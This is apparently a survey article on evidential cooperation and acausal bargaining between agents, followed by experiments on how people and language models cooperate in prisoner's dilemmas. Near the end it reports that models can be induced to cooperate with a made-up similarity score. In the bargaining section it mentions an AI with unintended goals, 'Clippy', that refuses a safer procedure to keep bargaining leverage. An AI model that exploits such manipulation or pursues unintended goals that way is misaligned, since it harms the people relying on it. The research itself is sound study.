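A player who can simulate the other program can sometimes measure the dependence directly, by running it many times against a program that cooperates and one that defects, then comparing how often it cooperates with each. For the ε-grounded program, she would find that d = 1 − ε. The test lets her observe both cases, including the one that won't occur in the real game. It would mislead her about a program such as CliqueBot, which responds to the text of her code. Distant traders can't use the test because they have no program to run.

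For the statistical route, researchers could test the claim on people, though they can't rerun a distant civilisation. They could give an unfamiliar decision of this kind to people who understand the argument for ECL and don't know how others have responded. The test would be how much one person's choice improves predictions about people with different values, compared with predictions about people with the same values. Giving the same people the same decision on different days would test Buhler's claim about fragility. Researchers could also give copies of one program different goals and see whether the copies still choose alike. Several groups have begun to measure how similarly language models decide.

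Such results might not apply to a particular person, because a correlation across a population can disappear once she takes account of what she knows about herself, as it did for the smokers who noticed their cravings. If the results revealed how many people cooperate, her own choice would also give her less additional evidence about what others choose, so the most useful studies would show how choices vary with values without revealing the overall rate. Even a close match between the choices of people with different values might not extend to aliens. Those people share an ancestry and much of a culture, which, on Buhler's argument, could be why their choices match.

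## How the terms of cooperation are settled

Agents who want to cooperate still have to decide how much each will do for the others. In the standard game the players are in identical positions, so mutual cooperation is the obvious plan. If they differ in what they own, want or can do, many bargains may be better for everyone than no bargain. Agents who can't negotiate then have to choose the same bargain independently.

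### Six cakes and no negotiation

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players whose decisions are strongly correlated. They own vanilla and strawberry cakes, know one another's tastes and may send each other any amount of cake. They can't talk, and each sends her cake before receiving any.

| | Value of a vanilla cake | Value of a strawberry cake | Cakes at the start | Cakes after one possible exchange | Utility |
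|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 3 → 5 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 3 → 4 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 1 → 2 |

A causal decision theorist keeps all her cake, although this exchange would benefit everyone. The exchange could be improved if player 1 then swapped her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which would raise her utility to 6 and leave player 3 no worse off. Another division gives player 1 two and a half vanilla cakes, player 2 both strawberry cakes and player 3 the remaining vanilla, for utilities of 5, 8 and 1.5. Player 2 greatly prefers this division to the exchange in the table, but player 3 does not. Since the players can cut the cakes, infinitely many divisions benefit all three.

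Correlation between the players' decisions is not enough on its own to settle the terms of cooperation. If player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, this may be evidence that player 2 sends some vanilla cake back, but nothing in the situation determines how much vanilla cake corresponds to one strawberry cake.

### One weighted sum for everybody

Oesterheld proposes that participants in ECL all maximise a *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of their own utility functions:

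u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

A version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. If u* never ranks prospect A below prospect B when no agent prefers B to A, then u* must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions with no negative weights. The theorem does not determine the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own values.

Agents who give their own utility extra weight lose some of the possible gains from cooperation. Suppose two agents can each take 10 units of utility for themselves or give the other 11. If each counts her own utility 20% more heavily than the other's, she values the 10 units at 12 and keeps them, so both get 10 when they could have had 11.

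Treutlein proves a result for agents whose values are additive, meaning that what happens in one region doesn't change the value of what happens in another. If each agent can shift smoothly between helping one set of values and helping another, the outcome is inefficient whenever two agents weight those values differently. Suppose that, at the margin, one agent can turn 1 unit for Alice into 2 for Bob, while a second can turn 1 unit for Bob into 1 for Alice. If the first takes 1 from Alice and the second takes 1.5 from Bob, Alice and Bob each end up 0.5 better off. Such gains remain available unless the agents' exchange rates match, which requires them to use the same weights. If their options change abruptly rather than smoothly, slightly different weights may do no harm.

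Additive values also let each agent maximise the sum in her own region without knowing what the others are doing. Someone who cares about average welfare can't do this. Nor can someone who wants a theorem to have at least one proof somewhere in the universe, because whether it's worth proving depends on whether somebody else has proved it.

In the cake game, equal weights give all the vanilla to player 1 and all the strawberry to player 2, for utilities of 8, 8 and 0. Any other weights also leave at least one of the three players with nothing unless they produce a tie, because each flavour goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it. Weights of 2, 1 and 4 produce ties, because a vanilla cake adds 4 to the weighted sum whether it goes to player 1 or 3, and a strawberry cake adds 4 whether it goes to player 2 or 3. But the sum is then the same for good divisions as for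 the one that leaves player 3 with nothing. With diminishing returns, these divisions would usually no longer have equal sums.

### Choosing the weights

Giving the agents' utility functions equal weight means little until the agents agree on a common scale. Doubling every number in one agent's utility function doesn't change what she would choose, but it doubles her influence on the sum of everyone's utilities.

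One way to put agents' utilities on a common scale is to set each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would devote half her resources to his wishes and get little back. The method also gives little weight to an agent who cares almost entirely about something rarely attainable, because ordinary choices barely change her score.

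Another remedy is to rescale the utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives a two-player game where this fails. If both players do what is best for themselves, both get 0. Player 1 could instead give up 1 so that player 2 gains 3, while player 2's only alternative would lower player 1's utility by 3 and her own by 1. Their utilities already vary equally, so maximizing the rescaled sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice. She ends up with −1 and has no reason to take part. The case is extreme, because no bargain could have left player 1 with more than 0, but it shows that a rule for setting weights doesn't guarantee that everyone gains.

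Oesterheld would require the compromise to give everyone the same expected gain. He leaves open which baseline to measure the gain against and whether values with more supporters or resources should receive more.

The right weights can also depend on when the agents choose them. In another of his examples, two agents will each control a distant cake machine, which we assume is equally likely to make strawberry or vanilla. Agent 1 values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and agent 2 the reverse. Each can send one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other.

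Before the two agents learn the flavour, their positions are symmetrical and equal weights seem fair. Under those weights, all the cake goes to whoever likes it more. That agent gets 2.2 cakes worth 4.4, so each agent's expected value is 2.2. If they wait until they know the flavour, the one who likes it less would get nothing under equal weights and so has a reason to insist on different ones. With weights that make a cake count equally for both, each sends the other 1.2 cakes, and the expected value for each, judged before they learn the flavour, is only 1.8. Updateless agents would keep the equal weights. Nguyen and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* similarly says that updatelessness arguably makes many interactions more symmetrical.

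### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and then work out the weights. The *Nash bargaining solution* (John Nash, 1950) is the outcome that maximises the product of all agents' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each agent gets without a bargain.

In the cake game, the disagreement point is 3, 3 and 1. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, no cake counts for more than 4, so the six cakes can produce a weighted total of at most 24. The starting utilities account for 2 × 3 + 3 + 4 × 1 = 13 of this, which leaves 11. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the players' gains, an efficient division of this kind satisfies

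2g₁ + g₂ + 4g₃ = 11

The product g₁g₂g₃ is largest when the three terms on the left are equal, at 11/3 each. The gains are then about 1.8, 3.7 and 0.9. These gains result when player 1 gets 2.42 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets 1.67 strawberry cakes and player 3 gets the rest.

| Division | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
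| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains. It doesn't depend on the scale used for anyone's utilities, since doubling one player's utilities doubles the product for every division. It is also efficient, leaves nobody worse off than without an agreement, treats players alike and doesn't change if the players lose options they weren't going to use. No other solution meets all these conditions. Economists also predict this result when two people take turns making offers and there is a very small chance after each refusal that talks will collapse.

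For agents who can't talk, Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a *Schelling point*, an option that each picks because she expects the others to pick it too. Distant reasoners might also find this solution, because it is a simple rule with many independent justifications. Its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives every player the same fraction of her largest possible gain, which is about 26% in the cake game. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, but admits that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The number of papers on Earth is weak evidence about what aliens would find natural, so the case for the Nash solution depends mostly on the argument from simplicity.

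Players who agree on the Nash division still have to coordinate. Players 1 and 3 own one strawberry cake each and have to send player 2 a total of 1.67 cakes. If both send everything, player 3 gets no strawberry cake, and if both reserve a third of a cake for player 3, player 2 gets less than planned. Everyone still gains in either case.

The solution also depends on the disagreement point. In one of Treutlein's games, both players get 3 without a deal, but one could threaten an act that would leave her with 2 and the other with −3. If the threat counts as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives her 4.75 and the other 2.5, so the threatened player does worse than without bargaining. Treutlein thinks threats should matter less in ECL, where nobody can issue one, but regards the choice of disagreement point as unsolved.

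### Equilibria for agents whose choices are linked

No one sends cake in a Nash equilibrium, because any player who did could do better by keeping hers while the others' choices stayed fixed. Spohn and Radzvilas's *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* traces this to the assumption that players regard one another's choices as evidentially independent. Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) drops that assumption so that cooperation can be rational in a single prisoner's dilemma.

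A *dependency equilibrium* assigns a probability to each combination of acts so that every act a player might choose has the highest expected utility for her, conditional on choosing it. In the standard game, suppose the players will almost certainly both cooperate, and that in the rare cases when one defects, so does the other. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1. As the chance of defection shrinks to zero, this becomes an equilibrium in which both cooperate. The example includes rare defections because one can't calculate a probability conditional on an act that never happens. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and so is a mixture in which each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect and their acts match 75% of the time. In this mixture, the dependence d is 1/2 and both acts are worth 1.5.

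Treutlein extends the idea to agents who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. He shows that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The players need only believe that if one of them departs from the plan, the others will go back to pursuing their own interests. The Nash division of the cakes therefore qualifies, as does every other division that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. The concept shows that such beliefs can be consistent, but it gives the players almost no help in choosing a bargain.

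### When the sides have different things to offer

The range of possible bargains shrinks when the dependence is weaker. In an example from Finnveden, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. They choose at the same time, and each thinks that doing her or his part makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to do the same. If Bob's part is to send x dollars, then:

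- Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1, so x must be above $2.
- Bob expects to gain 2.5 − x, so x must be below $2.50.

If Alice and Bob were each certain that the other would match, any sum between $1 and $5 would work. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents. The Nash solution would be $2.25, with expected gains of 12.5 cents for Alice and 25 cents for Bob.

As in the exchange of paperclips for staples, a bargain exists if a certain product is above 1. For two individuals, one of whom can scale the help up or down, the factors are the two dependences and each side's *leverage*, which is the benefit it gives the other side per unit of its own loss. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If both dependences fell to 0.4, it would be 0.8, and no sum would be acceptable to both.

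Finnveden isn't sure whether his procedure for finding a joint policy still works when people only guess at one another's beliefs, or whether a rough human attempt is evidence about what far more sophisticated agents do.

Oesterheld thinks people may be able to get many of the gains of cooperation by following informal rules. One is to avoid damaging a widely held value for a small benefit to one's own. Another is to stop spending on disputes in which the two sides are about equally strong. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money that would cancel out and give it to a cause both support.

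### Groups that do better on their own

Some agents may prefer a smaller bargain that leaves others out. Treutlein describes three players who each get 3 without cooperation. Players 1 and 2 can each choose an act that gives 2.5 to both of them, or one that gives 2 to all three. Player 3 can do little for anyone else. If players 1 and 2 cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each. Under the Nash solution for all three, they get 4.33 each and player 3 gets 5.67, so players 1 and 2 would rather leave player 3 out.

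An updateless agent who might have been any of the three players would still have a reason to help everyone. The average payoff is 5 if players 1 and 2 always help everyone (4, 4 and 7), compared with 4.33 if the pair breaks away.

Matters are worse when a bargain between two agents harms a third. In Finnveden's version, two agents can each press a button that takes $1 from the presser and $1 from a bystander and gives the other agent $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the bystander loses $2. The bystander can pay $1 to give each of them $1. If all three cooperate, their combined gain is $3, so fully compensating the bystander would leave the other two with only $1.50 each, less than the $2 each they would get by cooperating without her.

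A participant who would prefer that nobody cooperated won't be moved by the usual warning that others will stop if she does. Finnveden wonders whether she might help anyway, taking her own help as evidence that the others would send her something, and so lose $1.50 instead of $2. He doesn't know whether it would be reasonable for her to believe this.

Treutlein proves that when values are additive, there is always a stable outcome, one that no group would abandon, if a group that leaves must expect outsiders to make the efficient bargain that is worst for it. If the group can instead expect outsiders simply to pursue their own values, there may be no stable outcome.

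### Incompatible demands

Agents that simulate a particular agent can make their help conditional on exact terms, but they still have to choose the terms. In the standard game, conditional programs can sustain payoffs of 2 for each player, or 2.4 for one and 1.2 for the other. If each player submits a program that cooperates only if that player gets 2.4, both programs defect and each player gets 1.

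DiGiovanni distinguishes this kind of *bargaining problem* from a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone wants the same outcome and only needs a way to reach it. Conditional programs solve collective-action problems. Greater intelligence may not solve bargaining problems, because the obstacle is another agent who may be just as intelligent.

Suppose two principals each submit a program, and they share $100 if the programs agree on a division and get nothing otherwise. A firm program insists on $75. A yielding program proposes an even split but accepts $25 if the other is firm. This is a game of Chicken. If q is the probability that the other program yields, the expected payoff is 75q dollars for a firm program and 25 + 25q for a yielding one, so a firm program is better when q is above 1/2. If both principals put q at 60%, both submit firm programs and get nothing. Each may have chosen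 sensibly given her beliefs, although both regret the result.

An agent who can show that she is already committed to demanding $75 may get it, since the other agent's best reply is to yield. This creates a *commitment race*, in which each agent tries to commit first, without taking the other's commitment into account.

Instead of hurrying to commit, an updateless agent can take her time and later do what a wiser version of her earlier self would have committed to, ignoring any news that would weaken her position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent who hadn't thought of some other fair division. But that news includes the other agent's demand. If two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken simultaneously. Each will stand firm if she assigns a high enough prior probability to the other yielding,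 and their priors needn't match.

This limits how much updatelessness can help settle the terms of a bargain. It helped the owners of the cake machines because they started with the same beliefs and in symmetrical positions, but agents from separate civilisations may not start that way.

### Limiting the damage

A common proposal is to demand a fair share and reject offers more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two agents are splitting $100 and one insists on $75. If the other accepts the remaining $25 only 60% of the time, the first gets $45 on average, less than the $50 she could have had by asking for half. This discourages greedy demands from anyone who knows about the policy and responds to it. DiGiovanni objects that the greedy agent may refuse to lower her demand, for the same reason that the fair agent won't give in to her. He also doubts that all capable agents will adopt the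 policy on their own. Two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently, or have learned to bargain against different opponents.

He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

Yudkowsky's proposal deals with honest disagreement about what is fair. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side disagrees, the agent offers to take 98 while the other gets 99, then 96 while the other gets 98, and so on. The two agents' offers should meet at an outcome that wastes a little but is much better than a fight. Since each concession also lowers the other side's payoff, neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

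A procedure that makes disagreement less dangerous can work once both agents have adopted it, but one may refuse. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy, whose goals its makers didn't intend, expects an AI called Friendly to back down if the alternative is a fight. Friendly might demand more if the procedure made disagreement safer, so Clippy refuses to adopt it. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but what it would have demanded otherwise is hard to verify. DiGiovanni considers *safe Pareto improvements* the closest thing to a solution, though not a complete one. These are changes to the rules that leave every side at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone.

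Demanding a larger share is less tempting when reaching a bargain matters much more than its terms. Treutlein discusses such a model from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which value grows with the logarithm of resources. Suppose two sides with different values each control half of all regions, and each region holds a billion units of resources. Without a bargain, each side gets an average value of about 10.4 per region. An even split of every region gives each side about 20.0, while a three-quarter share gives about 20.4. Demanding three quarters instead of half is then worthwhile only if the other side is at least 96% likely to accept. When splitting $100, where value is proportional to money, 67% would be enough.

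### How closely the parties must agree beforehand

Small disagreements about terms affect the two routes differently. Suppose player 2 in the cake game follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the other two follow Nash's. If all three send the cake their own rule prescribes, and players 1 and 3 coordinate their strawberry, they get about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9, which is almost exactly the Nash division. Now suppose they submit programs instead. Player 1's program requires the 4.8 that both rules give her, player 2's requires the 6.7 that Nash's rule gives her, and player 3's requires the 2.3 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her. No division meets all three requirements, so the players keep their own cake and get 3, 3 and 1.

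Agents that cooperate by simulating each other need compatible demands, or programs flexible enough to accept several ways of dividing the gains. A more flexible program avoids more conflicts but is easier to exploit. But simulation also lets each agent make sure that she gives nothing unless she receives what she asked for.

Participants in ECL can accept different amounts, but they have to choose the amounts by similar reasoning. If player 1 adopts the Nash solution because it is simple and fair, this may be evidence that similar players do so as well. If she adopts the rule that gives her the most, the corresponding choice for player 2 is the rule that favours player 2. Treutlein has no proof that one's own choice of rule is evidence of what other agents choose, and calls this inference a judgement of psychological plausibility. His model also assumes that everyone starts with the same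 probabilities for the kinds of agents that exist, which he considers unrealistic for people.

He also doubts that ECL can avoid the bargaining problems that acausal traders face, because similar agents may also have to model each other. An agent's commitments about how to respond may then affect what she should expect the other to do, so she can't settle her beliefs before choosing her terms. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's work, connected this difficulty with his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

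## What people and language models do

Several experiments test whether people and language models cooperate for the reasons the two routes describe. They show how agents reason, but not which decision theory is right. If every player in a study defected against a copy of herself, an evidential decision theorist could say they were all mistaken, and a causal decision theorist could say the same if they all cooperated.

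### Players who don't know the other's choice

Of Hofstadter's 20 friends, the 14 who defected earned $43 each and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. With his payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate if she thinks each of the others has more than a 5/7 chance (about 71%) of choosing as she does. Most of his friends either doubted that the others were that likely to choose as they did or thought it irrelevant.

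Their replies don't show how strongly their choices depended on one another. A cooperator had five cooperators among her 19 opponents and a defector had six, so the estimated dependence is −1/19, but any mixed result would give that figure because a cooperator isn't one of her own opponents. Measuring d would take many rounds with different groups. The replies don't show motives either, since a friend who cooperated out of kindness sent the same answer as one who had followed Hofstadter's argument.

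The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came closer to separating these motives in 1992. Students in their experiment played a series of single-round prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents, and sometimes learned the opponent's choice before making their own.

| What the player knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 97% | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 84% | 16% |
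| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 63% | 37% |

Kindness, or a wish to return a favour, could explain why 16% of players cooperated with a known cooperator, but it can't easily explain why 37% cooperated when they didn't know the opponent's choice. The opponent had either cooperated or defected, so if players had treated each possibility as they did when they knew, between 3% and 16% of them would have cooperated.

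Evidential reasoning predicts the higher figure, because a player's own choice is evidence about her opponent's only until she learns what the opponent did.

Shafir and Tversky instead thought that people facing uncertainty often don't work through what they would do in each case. A student who knows the opponent's choice compares only two outcomes, and defecting pays her more, while a student who doesn't know considers all four and may be drawn to mutual cooperation as the best result for the pair. They also described "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, though they don't believe it can. The experiment can't distinguish these people from evidential reasoners, since both cooperate more when the other's choice is unknown.

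### Fischer's similarity threshold

An evidential reasoner's cooperation should also depend on how similar she thinks the other player is. The psychologist Ilan Fischer made this the basis of a theory called *subjective expected relative similarity*. According to Fischer, each player estimates the probability that the other will choose as she does, and cooperates if it exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The threshold is then

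(T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

In the standard game this is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, the same as the threshold for a match derived earlier. In Hofstadter's game it is 5/7.

In one experiment with 215 undergraduates, Fischer varied the threshold and how similar the players believed they were. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Threshold of the game | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 33% | 59% |
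| 80% | 25% | 34% |

Both changes had the predicted effect. Greater similarity raised cooperation by 26 percentage points in the game with the lower threshold and by only 9 in the other. This would be expected if many players in the high-similarity group put the chance of a match between 63% and 80%. In another experiment, greater similarity raised cooperation by 13 points at the lower threshold (from 67% to 80%) and by 30 at the higher one (from 40% to 70%), so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

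People may also simply be kinder to those who resemble them. In 2004, Jerry Burger and colleagues found that people were more willing to help a stranger who shared their birthday, though a birthday is no evidence of how someone makes decisions. A kind player would also respond to the payoffs, because a lower threshold means mutual cooperation gains more relative to the other payoffs.

Combining the two designs would help separate these explanations. If similar players cooperate because each one's choice is evidence of the other's, the effect of similarity should disappear once they know what the other has done. Much of it should remain if they cooperate because they like each other.

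### Telling language models how similar they are

Two copies of one language model can play each other, so the twin argument applies to them more directly than to people. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models nearly always defect in single-round dilemmas when they have no information about similarity, whether or not they reason before answering.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) added a similarity score to the standard game, which they gave to nine models. They labelled the acts A0 and A1 and instructed each model to maximise its own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and that the other agent had the same information. The model replied with a probability for each act, and the researchers collected ten replies at every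 similarity level.

| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Moved sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both acts at every level, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |
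| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to always defecting |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The researchers chose mostly models that were cheap enough to test repeatedly, so these weren't the most capable models available.

How a model should use the similarity score depends on what "similar" means. An earlier version of the prompt said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models interpreted in at least three incompatible ways. The final version specified that the similarity was in how the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, but this still allowed different calculations.

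In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a score of 80% as the chance that the other agent would reach the same conclusion. That made cooperating worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. On this reading, cooperating is better only if the score is above 75%. In another reply, Qwen 3.5 27B took a score of 40% to mean that the other agent would copy its choice 40% of the time and otherwise defect. That made cooperating worth 0.8 and defecting 1, so it defected. On this reading, cooperating is better at any score above 50%. A model that cooperates at 60% may therefore reason no more evidentially than one that cooperates only once the score reaches 80%.

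Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave the causalist's reply to Hofstadter. At a score of 100%, it reasoned that both players would recognise defecting as the dominant choice and so would defect. GPT 5.4 mini gave much the same argument.

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was a common justification at all levels of similarity, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more frequent as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of replies. This counts against kindness as the main explanation for cooperation, although a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

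### An equilibrium for partly similar players

Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium* to describe this behaviour. Suppose all players follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching to a different one. She assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. The players are in equilibrium if no switch would benefit her under this assumption.

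In the standard game, two players who both defect get 1 each. If one switches to cooperating, the other switches too with probability b, so the first player expects 2b. She does better by switching if b is above 1/2.

Now suppose both are cooperating and getting 2 each. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 if the other follows and 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

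This is less than 2 if b is above 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium. If b is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The threshold is the same as the earlier one for d because b has the same role here.

When b is 0, the other players never follow and the concept reduces to a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, they always follow, and the players choose whichever shared strategy is best for each of them, as in Hofstadter's argument. Between these extremes, some games have no similarity equilibrium. In one version of the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and slightly undercutting the other is profitable. If b is between 2/5 and 1/2, at least one seller always has a switch that looks worthwhile. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of how models decide, and accept that a causal decision theorist would reject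 it as advice.

The predicted threshold describes some models' behavior fairly well. When the researchers made the other player's cooperation worth 3 or 7 more, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%, respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once scores reached between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 should make no difference, and it made almost none. Gemini also came closer to the prediction when it reasoned for longer, switching abruptly to cooperation at about 50%.

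The concept is less successful with more players. In a three-player game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pool, and every contribution returns half a unit to each player. Someone who contributes gets half a unit back from her own contribution and expects half a unit times b from each of the other two. She should contribute if

0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × b > 1

so the threshold is again 1/2. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a score of 50% may look discouraging because it leaves only a 25% chance that both of the others join in. But a player benefits from each contribution separately, so she doesn't need both.

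The models' answers also depended on wording. An agent that estimated d consistently would respond the same way to "10% different" as to "90% similar". But when the prompt used "different", Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude always defected.

### Similarity scores that mean nothing

A score is useful to an evidential reasoner only if it reflects how the other agent makes this kind of decision. To test whether the models took this into account, Kundu and colleagues varied the stated source of the score. The sources included a personality test, moral dilemmas, questions about Newcomb-like problems and a list of career interests with items such as driving a bus. The models responded to all of them in much the same way, although the prompt asked them to consider how relevant the source was.

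In two further cases, the score was noise. An outside process repeatedly tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched. These matches give no information about whether both agents will cooperate, so d should be the same at every score. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek and Gemma identified the score as noise and mostly defected, but when every result matched, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

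These results weaken the case that the models cooperate because they have worked out what their choices are evidence of. Some models may respond to the word "similar" much as people respond to a shared birthday. The results also suggest that such models are easy to exploit, since anyone can get them to cooperate by making up a high score.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models and had them play one another. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers to a set of questions. In the second method, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and rated how similar they were. The table shows the average payoff, where 1 means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated.

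| Questions behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

When the scores came from matching answers to the moral and personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection, which Kundu and colleagues describe as 72% of optimal welfare. They compared this with Tewolde and colleagues' results for repeated play, reputations, a mediator and binding contracts. Matching answers ranked second, just ahead of the mediator. Scores from the models' own judgements ranked from first, alongside contracts, to fourth, depending on the questions and on how much of one another's answers and reasoning the models could read.

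The bottom row shows how unreliable the models' judgements of their similarity can be. Their answers to the academic questions rarely matched, so scores based on matching answers led almost all of them to defect. But when the models read one another's reasoning, they judged themselves to be very similar and cooperated, even though reasoning in a similar style is weak evidence of reaching the same decision.

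The average also doesn't show which models gain. GPT 5.4 mini was one of the five models, and it had defected at every similarity score. If it always defected and the other four always cooperated, the average over all pairings, including each model with itself, would be 1.8. GPT 5.4 mini would get 3 against each of the other models, and they would get 0 against it. The highest average in any version of the experiment was also 1.8. A high similarity score can therefore harm a model that relies on it if the other model answers personality questions the same way but draws a different conclusion from the score.

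### Shared reasoning and shared identity

Models might cooperate with copies because copies reason as they do, or because models favour their own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the choices of each were equally correlated with their own. They therefore seem to cooperate with copies because they expect them to choose alike, as the twin argument requires. The models differed in other ways, and the same instruction to be rational changed some models' behaviour in opposite directions.

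An earlier experiment is harder to interpret. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing a repeated public goods game against themselves, and this significantly changed how much they contributed. In a repeated game, a player can affect what the others do later, so even a causal decision theorist might contribute more, or less, if she thought she knew how they would respond.

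Models can also infer similarity without a score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent considers many hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself and the other agents, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Two agents that run similar programs are simpler to describe than two unrelated ones, so the agent starts out expecting some similarity. When it considers cooperating, it therefore raises its estimate that similar agents will cooperate too.

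If the true universe is among the hypotheses, these agents eventually predict one another consistently, and each comes close to doing the best it can given its own beliefs about how their choices are linked. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those beliefs match the true similarity. The researchers define a separate *embedded equilibrium* for when they do.

In a later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues report that model agents that plan optimally consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could see complete records of their earlier dealings with each other, or of how each had played against the same computer-controlled characters. The recent models that defected in single rounds had different information, so the two findings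 may not conflict. Records of direct dealings could also lead a model to return a favour or punish a betrayal. Records of play against third parties are better evidence for the statistical route, because they show how similarly the two agents behave without giving either a favour to return.

### Which decision theory models prefer

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. Oesterheld and four co-authors compiled questions on Newcomb-like problems. 130 of them are about attitudes, and an answer to these can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. They found that more capable models tended to favour EDT more. Anthropic found the same tendency when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

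A high score on these questions doesn't show that a model follows EDT rather than FDT, since the two often give the same answer. Emery Cooper, a co-author, looked at 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the EDT answer. She thinks EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem in which EDT, with the tickle defence, allows smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose FDT in all 100 replies when asked which theory is correct.

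An agent can also favour EDT and still defect often. Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. A model that follows EDT should defect against an opponent it knows nothing about unless it has another reason to think d is above 1/2.

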